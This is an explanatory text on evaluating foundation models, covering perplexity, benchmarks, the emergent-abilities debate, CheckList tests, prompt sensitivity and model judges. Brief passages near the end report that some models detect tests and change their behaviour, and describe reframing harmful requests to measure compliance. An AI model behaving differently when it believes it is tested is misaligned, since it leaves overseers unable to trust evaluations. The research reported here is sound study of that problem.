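| LoRA | Small added matrices; the original weights stay frozen | Weights and gradients for the added matrices, or a provider's service | As for full fine-tuning, plus the rank, the scaling constant and the choice of matrices |
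| Soft prompt or prefix | Learned vectors in front of the text, or at every layer | Gradients for those vectors and a way to insert them | Training examples and settings, number of vectors, their starting values |
| In-context learning | The text of the prompt | Outputs only; token probabilities if the tester scores answers by them | Exact wording, examples and their order, labels, scoring rule, temperature |
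| Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | Usually many or all weights | Weights and gradients, or a provider's service | Training data, source of the rewards, size of the penalty, number of training steps; for an outside tester, the dated version of the model |
| Retrieval, tools and harness | The text the model receives and what software does with its replies | Outputs only, plus control of the surrounding software | Document collection, search method, tools, memory, number of attempts, temperature |

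## What evaluation problems did the 2021 Stanford report identify?

The usual way of testing machine-learning systems does not fully suit foundation models, because an adapted model's test score reflects both the base model and the adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues discuss these difficulties in the Stanford report's section on evaluation, where they name three purposes of evaluation: tracking progress, understanding what a model does, and documenting its behaviour for decision-makers.

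For a spam filter, comparing models, understanding them and documenting them are all straightforward. A developer can run an old filter and a new one on the same emails to see which makes fewer mistakes, examine the mistakes to find out which kinds of email cause trouble, and publish the error rates for customers. All three tasks are harder with foundation models. Nobody can compare two of them on a task before adapting both, and the best adaptation for one may not be the best for the other. To understand a model, a tester needs a list of what to look for, but models acquire skills that nobody thought to include. Documentation should help readers make decisions, but a hospital and a games company that use the same base model need different information about it.

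Bommasani and colleagues therefore separate intrinsic evaluation, which measures properties of the base model apart from any one task, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures an adapted model on its task. RoBERTa's score on film reviews is an extrinsic result because it depends on the LoRA training as well as on RoBERTa. The provider of a base model, a developer who builds on it and a regulator may each need both kinds of evaluation for different decisions.

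### Perplexity

An obvious intrinsic measure is how well a model does at its own pretraining exercise. For a model that predicts the next token, the usual figure is perplexity. A program takes text from outside the training data, records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of predictions. Take "I like Brussels sprouts" again, and suppose the model gives "like" a probability of 0.05, "Brussels" 0.001 and "sprouts" 0.8. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 6.91 and 0.22. Their average is 3.38, and e to that power is about 29. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 29 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives 0.1, 0.004 and 0.9 has a perplexity of about 14.

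Perplexity requires no labels or adaptation, and it improves very regularly as models grow. The average in the example, 3.38, is the model's loss. Researchers have found formulas, called scaling laws, that predict the loss from the amount of computation and data and the number of parameters. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes these trends as straight lines on logarithmic axes, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude.

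Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless had two objections to judging models this way. One is that scores from models with different training objectives are not comparable. Given "I like ___ sprouts", BERT might assign "Brussels" a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.1. A GPT-type model, which predicts the word from "I like" alone, might assign it 0.001, a perplexity of 1,000. BERT's task is easier, so its lower perplexity does not make it the better model.

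Comparisons can go wrong even between models with the same objective. Suppose another model's vocabulary splits "sprouts" into "sprout" and "s", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 1. It assigns the sentence the same probability as the first model did, but it makes four predictions instead of three, so its perplexity is about 13 instead of 29. A tester can correct for this by averaging over words or characters. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that they also complicate comparisons between model families.

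The other objection is that perplexity is only useful if it tracks something people care about, such as the quality of the text a model writes. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that it had done so in some contexts, but they expected the connection to fail for more varied abilities and for qualities other than accuracy. Ganguli and colleagues soon supplied an example by measuring toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, in text from models of increasing size. Toxicity rose steadily with size, although larger models predict text better. According to Wei and colleagues, other researchers found that a prompt with examples of helpful and harmless answers could reduce this toxicity, so the result depended on adaptation as well as size.

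### Combining scores from many tasks

Another way to judge a base model is to adapt it to many tasks and combine the scores. Bommasani and colleagues call collections of tasks such as GLUE and SuperGLUE meta-benchmarks. The argument for them is that the adapted models share only the base model. Poor adaptation might lower one score, but if a base model does well after adaptation to 50 tasks, its pretraining was probably good.

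A high average can also come from skilful adaptation. If one laboratory's model beats another's by two points, but that laboratory also tried more learning rates, readers can't tell from the scores how much of the lead came from the model itself. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) makes the same objection and recommends reporting the amount of computing used for pretraining and adaptation separately. Bommasani and colleagues wanted evaluators to account for adaptation resources in general, including the data used to choose a method.

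For the same reason, a task score is a poor guide to what a developer should improve. For example, when GPT-3 failed on WiC, the task about word meanings, Brown and colleagues suspected its left-to-right design and proposed training a model of similar size that works in both directions, as BERT does. But Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which also predicts from left to right, rose well above guessing when it was scaled from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. The design therefore did not make the task impossible, though it may have made it harder, since the much smaller BERT managed it after fine-tuning.

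A combined score is also a poor guide to any particular ability. GPT-3 had a higher SuperGLUE average than BERT but was worse at telling word meanings apart. Bommasani and colleagues warned that such an average could mislead policymakers in particular. They wanted to keep combined scores but add direct measurements of the base model.

### Measuring a base model directly

A tester can, for example, measure whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without training it to do so. For pairs such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks", the tester multiplies the model's token probabilities for each sentence and counts how often the grammatical one has the higher probability. Bommasani and colleagues admitted that such a test may still involve a task and some adaptation, but the aim is to get as close to the base model as possible.

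They expected direct measurements to identify specific things to fix and to be understandable to people outside the field. A policymaker worried about disinformation, for example, would learn more from a measurement of how persuasive a model's writing is than from its average SuperGLUE score. Direct measurements could also help researchers recognise a promising base model before anyone had found a good way to adapt it.

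The report described how to make such measurements as an open question. One suggestion was to adapt methods from psychology and linguistics, which already measure many of the same properties in people. Ettinger's robin sentences, which Marcus and Davis cited against BERT, are a test of this kind. Researchers have also adapted psychological tests of social bias for use on models. But a test that works on people may measure something else in a model. For example, a model may have memorised millions of exam questions from the web, which a student taking an exam probably has not.

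Bommasani and colleagues also suggested having people explore a model by interacting with it. Their main argument was that Brown and colleagues had identified in-context learning by working directly with GPT-3, while standard task tests offered no clear way to discover it. They hoped for methods that would organise such exploration and help identify new properties to test rigorously.

However, testers exploring a model can easily miss an ability. The Stanford report mentions that GPT-3's addition improved dramatically once users put commas in the numbers, so a tester who typed 12345 instead of 12,345 would have underestimated the model's ability to add. Nobody can try every prompt, so a failed test is only weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

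The tester also has to check that a direct measure captures what she intends it to measure. Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging it by its predictive validity, which is how well it predicts related outcomes later. To check the grammar test, a researcher could run it on 20 base models, adapt them all to correct essays, and see whether the models with higher grammar scores correct essays better. But the result would still depend on adaptation, because adapting the 20 models in a different way might rank them differently. Direct measurement therefore reduces an evaluation's dependence on adaptation but doesn't eliminate it.

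### Smaller benchmarks and more than accuracy

Traditional benchmarks consist mostly of training data, but a foundation model may need only a few examples in its prompt. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the makers of benchmarks could collect less data for each task and build smaller, better and more varied tests. This would make it practical to test skills for which data is rare or expensive. It would also let more people contribute, since only well-funded laboratories could pay crowdworkers to create datasets like ImageNet. They considered BIG-Bench, a collection to which many researchers contributed, an early step in this direction. According to Wei and colleagues, it grew to over 200 benchmarks.

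Small tests give less precise scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and on 10,000 questions by about 0.4. Averaging over many small tests helps to compare two models overall, but does not show reliably whether a model has one particular skill. Bommasani and colleagues had in mind benchmarks with fewer training examples, which can still have plenty of test questions.

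Bommasani and colleagues also wanted evaluators to report more than accuracy, including robustness (how well a model copes with altered or unfamiliar inputs), fairness, efficiency and environmental impact. Leaderboards usually rank models by a single figure. This has led to rapid progress on that figure, but critics doubted that the models had improved as much in general. The report cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

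If one model sorts 92% of complaints correctly and another sorts 90% at a tenth of the cost, a leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the first higher, though a company with millions of complaints may prefer the second. Bommasani and colleagues suggested letting readers set their own weights for criteria such as accuracy and cost and see how the ranking changes.

### Other early work on risks

Several other groups discussed evaluation in papers about harm. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a high score on a language test does not show that a model understands language. They also discussed the environmental impact of training and warned that developers were collecting more text than anyone could document afterwards. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind catalogued risks including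 discrimination, misinformation and malicious use.

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic came closest to the Stanford group's view of unforeseen skills. They argued that a model's overall loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than tomorrow's weather. Developers may not know about an ability, they added, until somebody happens to give the model the right input. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that let them discuss any topic with it.

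Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on a task they think no one should use them for. They gave models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend within two years. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program designed for this purpose, was right 66% of the time. When the prompt included the defendant's race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model's false alarms were less frequent than COMPAS's for both groups, and the researchers warned that the data contains measurement errors. Nobody had built the model to predict crime, and a benchmark for language skills would not have shown that it could do so almost as well as COMPAS.

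None of these groups thought a good benchmark score was enough to show that a model was safe, but they recommended different remedies. Bender and colleagues focused most on choosing and documenting the training data. A catalogue like Weidinger and colleagues' gives testers specific harms to measure. Ganguli and colleagues called for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and for tools that search across prompts for new abilities. The Stanford group was more concerned with comparing models fairly and working out what can be inferred about the base model from a score.

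A catalogue makes tests repeatable, so a developer can compare this year's model with last year's, but it covers only the harms its authors thought of. Red teaming can find others, but its results depend on who searches and for how long, and failing to find a harm does not show that none exists.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have since disagreed about how hard it is to predict a model's skills. Wei and colleagues, who included Bommasani, made the claim of unpredictability more precise. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

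Three-digit addition is a well-known example. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with 13 billion and 80% for the full model with 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

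A model's performance depends on more than its size. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Let p be the probability that a model gets one token right, and L the number of tokens in the answer. If the tokens are independent, then

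share of answers that are entirely right ≈ pᴸ

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to five imaginary models, from smallest to largest, that add numbers with five-digit sums. Each digit is one token.

| Model | Chance of getting a digit right | Answers entirely right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 0.01% | 4.25 |
| B | 35% | 0.5% | 3.25 |
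| C | 55% | 5% | 2.25 |
| D | 75% | 24% | 1.25 |
| E | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Each model gets one more digit right than the one before it, but a tester who counts only perfect answers finds almost no ability in A and B and a great deal in E. On a 100-question test, B will more likely than not score zero, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, so they checked the argument on real models. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, they saw the familiar jump in performance. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved steadily with model size. When they counted only perfect answers again but used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

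Wei and colleagues had already called this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. If there are two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, its jumps disappeared.

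In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. To produce a sudden jump themselves, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small transformers to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, but when they counted a success only if a model got every image in a series right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

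Schaeffer and colleagues' results show that a sudden jump in a score need not reflect a sudden improvement in the model, but they do not make abilities easy to forecast. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Strict scoring is also often the right choice, since a total with one wrong digit is no use to someone adding up invoices. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

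Later work has not settled the question. In February 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, that changed abruptly at the same point. Scoring thresholds cannot easily explain these changes, but results from small models are weak evidence about abilities such as arithmetic in large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

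*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal by Du and colleagues to define emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would restore some of perplexity's value, because developers could use the loss to judge when to test for an ability, but they would still have to know which ability to look for.

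In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) describe another explanation, that larger models are better at using examples in a prompt and that instruction tuning makes them better at following instructions. If so, some of what looks like a new ability is a better response to adaptation, which makes it even harder to tell what a test measures about the base model alone.

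Krakauer and colleagues also observe that some researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it. This is close to what Bommasani and colleagues meant. Their main point holds even if abilities grow smoothly, because testers measure only the abilities they think of. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models predicted reoffending more accurately, which nobody would have known without testing for it. The Stanford report also claims that abilities change in unexpected ways as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this claim by showing that some of those changes look gradual under a different score.

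### Evaluation problems in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Bommasani co-wrote, returns to several of these problems. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes a passage from it stating that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. Unforeseen skills therefore remain a problem, whether or not they appear in sudden jumps.

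In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Bommasani and colleagues had a similar concern in 2021. They worried that perplexity might not predict performance on tasks, and that combined task scores might not predict behaviour on new tasks.

AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The Stanford report's evaluation section did not mention this difficulty. Adding questions or measures does not solve it by itself, because the model may behave differently on all of them than it does in real use. Predictive validity also becomes harder to establish, since a researcher has to compare test results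 with what the model does when it does not detect a test.

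## What can behavioural tests show, and what do they miss?

The most common behavioural test measures accuracy on examples that the developer kept out of training. These tend to come from the same source as the training data, so a model can do well on them by relying on patterns that fail elsewhere. An accuracy figure also doesn't show which inputs cause the errors. Ribeiro and colleagues developed CheckList in 2020 to deal with both problems.

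### The CheckList grid

CheckList is a method for planning tests, with software that helps write them. The tester draws a grid with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test, and tries to fill every cell with tests. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed ten capabilities as a starting point. The examples below come from their tests of models that judge sentiment or decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

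| Capability | Example |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "That cabin crew is extraordinary" is positive |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms) | Becoming "more vocal" and "more outspoken" mean the same |
| Robustness | Misspelling "thanks" as "thakns" should change nothing |
| Names | Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" should not change the sentiment |
| Fairness | "I am a black woman" is neutral |
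| Order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive |
| Negation | "The food is not poor" is not negative |
| Coreference (what a pronoun refers to) | Whether "he would reject her" and whether "she would reject him" are different questions |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means the same as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" |
| Logic | If question 1 duplicates question 2, then question 2 duplicates question 1 |

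A minimum functionality test consists of short, simple inputs with known answers. To write many at once, the tester uses a template with lists of words to fill its slots:

```
I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

negation:       didn't, can't say I
positive verb:  love, like
thing:          food, flight, service
```

The software generates every combination of one entry from each list, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 negative sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". The tester can use RoBERTa to find more words. For "I really ___ the flight" it outputs "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

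An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not change the model's answer. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet that asks an airline to fly to Cuba should not change the predicted sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a test as failed when the predicted label changed and its probability shifted by more than 0.1.

In a directional test, the answer may change, but only in one direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet x, the model fails when

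p(positive | x + "You are lame.") > p(positive | x) + 0.1

Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled tweets, so a tester can run them on thousands of real ones. But a model that called every tweet positive would pass all the invariance tests, so the tester also needs some inputs with known answers.

### BERT and RoBERTa on CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models on SST-2, the film-review dataset, and tested them on sentences and tweets about airlines. The table shows error rates as percentages, with each model's ordinary error rate on SST-2 in the first row.

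| Test | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors on SST-2 | | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Plainly positive or negative words | "I despised that aircraft." | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Changed place name | "San Jose" becomes "Denver" | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Sentiment that changes over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negative opinion, negated at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 |
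| Negation far from the positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Question answered with "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Neutral statement | "The company is Australian." | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral statement | "This aircraft is not private." | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The last two rows look worst but are the least informative, because SST-2 has only two labels and nobody had taught these models to answer "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds, and a model trained on two labels seldom gives a probability in that range. These failures therefore mostly reflect how the task was defined. The two-label task also forced BERT to choose between positive and negative for sentences of the form "I am a black woman",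 but it did not determine which label BERT chose for each group. BERT called these sentences negative whenever the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

The failures on negation are more informative. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain negation, and BERT got 91.5% of these right, so a developer who checked that subset would have seen nothing wrong. Real reviews usually contain several clues to their sentiment, whereas the templates offer few besides the negation. Some of the failures may also occur because the model was trained on film reviews and the templates are about airlines.

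For the second task, the same two base models learned to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora. BERT's accuracy was 91.1% and RoBERTa's was 91.3%, both above the human score. But when one question asked about somebody's life "before becoming an agent" and the other "after becoming an agent", BERT called them duplicates every time and RoBERTa never did. On pairs with the same meaning, such as "more optimistic" and "less pessimistic", RoBERTa failed every time and BERT failed 69.4% of the time.

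Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the larger BERT on finding answers in a passage, where it had scored 93.2 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer. They gave it passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time.

These percentages apply only to sentences generated from templates. A model may fail 85% of the time on one pattern of negation, but that pattern may be rare in the messages customers send. Passing a test also proves little. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon passed the simple fairness tests, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

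### Does the grid help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with Microsoft's sentiment team, who already tested their product with public benchmarks, in-house benchmarks and customers' bug reports. In a session of about five hours, the team thought up roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many bugs they had not known about, and tested negation more thoroughly than their existing benchmark for it did. They also added ideas of their own, such as testing for sentiment hidden in hashtags like "#IHateYou". The session had no comparison group, so some of the benefit may have come from spending five hours only on testing.

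A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience of language processing, split into three groups of six, spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
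| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the gain. Participants with templates created about 40 times as many cases per test but found only 0.7 more bugs each on average, a difference too small to mean much with six people in a group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a rater who had written no tests gave almost the same totals.

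### When a prompt sets the task

BERT on Quora questions is a single adapted model, and one grid of ten capabilities and three test types has 30 cells. When a prompt sets the task, each wording produces a different adapted model. A company with 8 tasks, 5 candidate prompts for each and 3 base models to choose from has 120 adapted models, and

10 capabilities × 3 test types × 8 tasks × 5 prompts × 3 base models = 3,600 cells

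With 200 cases per cell, the company would have 720,000 outputs to score. Some cells stay empty because not every type of test suits every capability, but the company would have far fewer outputs to score if it could test one prompt and assume that the other four give similar results.

*Calibrate Before Use* showed in 2021 that GPT-3's accuracy can depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. With four labelled film reviews in the prompt, the version with 2.7 billion parameters scored from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending only on their order. The paper traces this to biases towards labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in pretraining. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

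The proposed remedy resembles the division that Brown and colleagues used on exam questions, but keeps the solved examples in the prompt. The tester replaces the review with "N/A", for which each label should get a probability of 0.5. In one prompt, "Positive" got 0.618. The tester then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". With four examples in the prompt, this correction raised the smaller model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The full GPT-3 already averaged 93.6% on film reviews before correction. Its standard deviation across sets of examples was 3.3 points on that task, but 10.9 points when it sorted news stories by topic.

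Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording and examples fixed and changed only the layout, such as capital letters, colons, spaces and the numbering of options. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread, the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, was 76. The spread persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

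Layout also affected comparisons between models. Sclar and colleagues compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. When one model beat the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the result by at least two points. They recommended reporting a range of scores across layouts instead of a single figure.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring?

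Sclar and colleagues scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, or by checking whether the output began with the expected text. Both methods can mark a good answer wrong. Suppose a chat model begins nearly every reply with "The answer is". The first token is then almost certain to be "The", and the labels A to D share the little probability that remains. The most probable label may not match the answer the model goes on to write, and a new prompt layout can change the labels' order.

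Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and used another language model to judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts when scored by label probabilities. When scored by the model judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

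Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under different prompts and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave almost the same stability as the judge, so good scoring does not always require a judge.

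As a check, Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 73% of the questions, every prompt led to the same verdict, which they took as evidence that prompts matter little. But on the other 27%, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA this happened for 48% of questions. A model's average can stay level because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A stable average may be enough for comparing two models, but not for predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly.

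Programs that search a reply for the chosen letter can also fail badly. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that such a program could not extract an answer from one 1.7-billion-parameter model's replies to 97.6% of ARC-Challenge questions, though for many other models this almost never happened. A tester who looked only at the score would conclude that the first model could not answer science questions.

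Scoring errors do not account for all the variation, however. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) studied prompts that assign a model a persona and found too few unreadable answers to explain the differences in performance. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tried 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions and got accuracies from 36% to 54%. Repeating each prompt three times left an uncertainty of about 3 points in each average. Chance alone would typically spread 17 such averages over about 11 points, so some of the 18-point range probably reflects real differences between the prompts.

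Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared types of prompt change on four families of open models. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that gave the most common answer. This share averaged 0.91 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.81 when they changed the layout and 0.41 when they reordered the options. Answers to questions about opinions and values were less stable than answers to factual ones, particularly when the order of the options changed.

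The figure for reordering may be misleading, because Kamal and colleagues may have compared letters rather than the options themselves. They describe converting substitute labels, such as numbers, back to the original letters, but for reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer. Suppose a model always picks "Paris", and the tester moves that option from A to B to C to D. The model's consistency is 1 if she compares the options it picks, but only 0.25 if she compares their letters, which would make a perfectly stable model look erratic.

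Recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem steadier when the prompt changes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with one letter. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts for any of the eight, and shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, but a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary, so its result is weaker evidence about harder questions. The two smallest models, which scored around 60%, had more room to vary, but their results were too noisy to rule out a small difference.

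Ku also shows how a small test can make a model appear sensitive to its prompt. On a single exam of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53.2% with the bare prompt and 70.1% with the one-letter prompt. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts.

### Answers without a fixed correct output

A multiple-choice question has one right answer, but when a model is asked to summarise a customer's complaint, thousands of different summaries may be acceptable, and no tester can list them all. Comparing the output with a single reference summary penalises good summaries that are worded differently. Invariance tests also become harder to define, since two summaries of the same complaint can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable.

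Testers therefore often use another language model as the judge. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, the judge received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. For a summary, there may be no correct answer to supply, so the tester has to describe a good one, for example one that names the product and invents nothing. The judge then has more to decide, and its decisions are harder to check.

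The scoring method can change what an experiment appears to find. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 open models and tried four ways of reframing each request. Compliance changed significantly in only one of the 140 combinations of model and framing when a program scored the replies by keyword, but in 21 when a model judged the same experiment.

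Judges make mistakes too, and a simple formula shows how these affect a score. Let a be the tested model's true accuracy, r the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 84%, and the judge rejects 5% of right answers from each. If model A writes so fluently that the judge accepts half of its wrong answers, but only a tenth of model B's, then A's measured accuracy is 0.76 + 0.10, or 86%, and B's is 0.798 + 0.016, or about 81%. The judge has reversed the ranking, and adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

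Steady scores do not prove that a judge is good, because a judge that accepted every answer would give 100% under every prompt. Hua and colleagues therefore compared their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with people and found close agreement. They also tried GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, and the average scores of all seven models stayed within a percentage point, though two judges can agree because they share a mistake. These results are good evidence that the judge works for short answers with a known solution, but they provide little evidence about essays or advice, where a judge may favour length or confidence.

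A model judge is itself an adapted model, made from a base model and a prompt. When testers change either, they have a different judge, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. To check for this, testers can keep a sample of answers graded by people and test every new judge on it.

### Tests written by language models

Writing the tests takes time as well. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven CheckList templates covering one or two capabilities. Their system has a language model write the templates instead. The model receives a description of the task, definitions, guidance and an output format. It has to rate its templates for fluency and return only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10. CheckList's software then fills in the templates, and a word-filling model adds more variants.

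An example from Xing and colleagues combines entries from six word lists to generate sentences such as "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight". The lists have 3, 2, 2, 8, 3 and 3 entries, which makes 864 sentences. Nearly all of them check whether the model can connect a negation with a positive verb later in the sentence, so they are far from 864 independent tests. A model that cannot make this connection may fail hundreds of times for that one reason.

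To make sure each sentence has the right label, the system also has several models vote and changes the label if the vote suggests it is wrong. Xing and colleagues report that their tests exposed errors in an average of 30.9% of cases for sentiment and 34.6% for judging whether two texts mean the same thing. They take a higher rate as a sign of better tests, but wrong labels would also raise it.

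Voting works only if the models make different mistakes. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed on every sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and Google's failed on 90.4%. If these three had voted on the labels, they would have replaced the right label with the wrong one every time. The risk is greater when developers adapt many models from the same few base models, because the voters may then share a defect with the model under test. A person who reads a few sentences from each template can catch such errors with little effort.

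### Models that recognise a test

All these methods become less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

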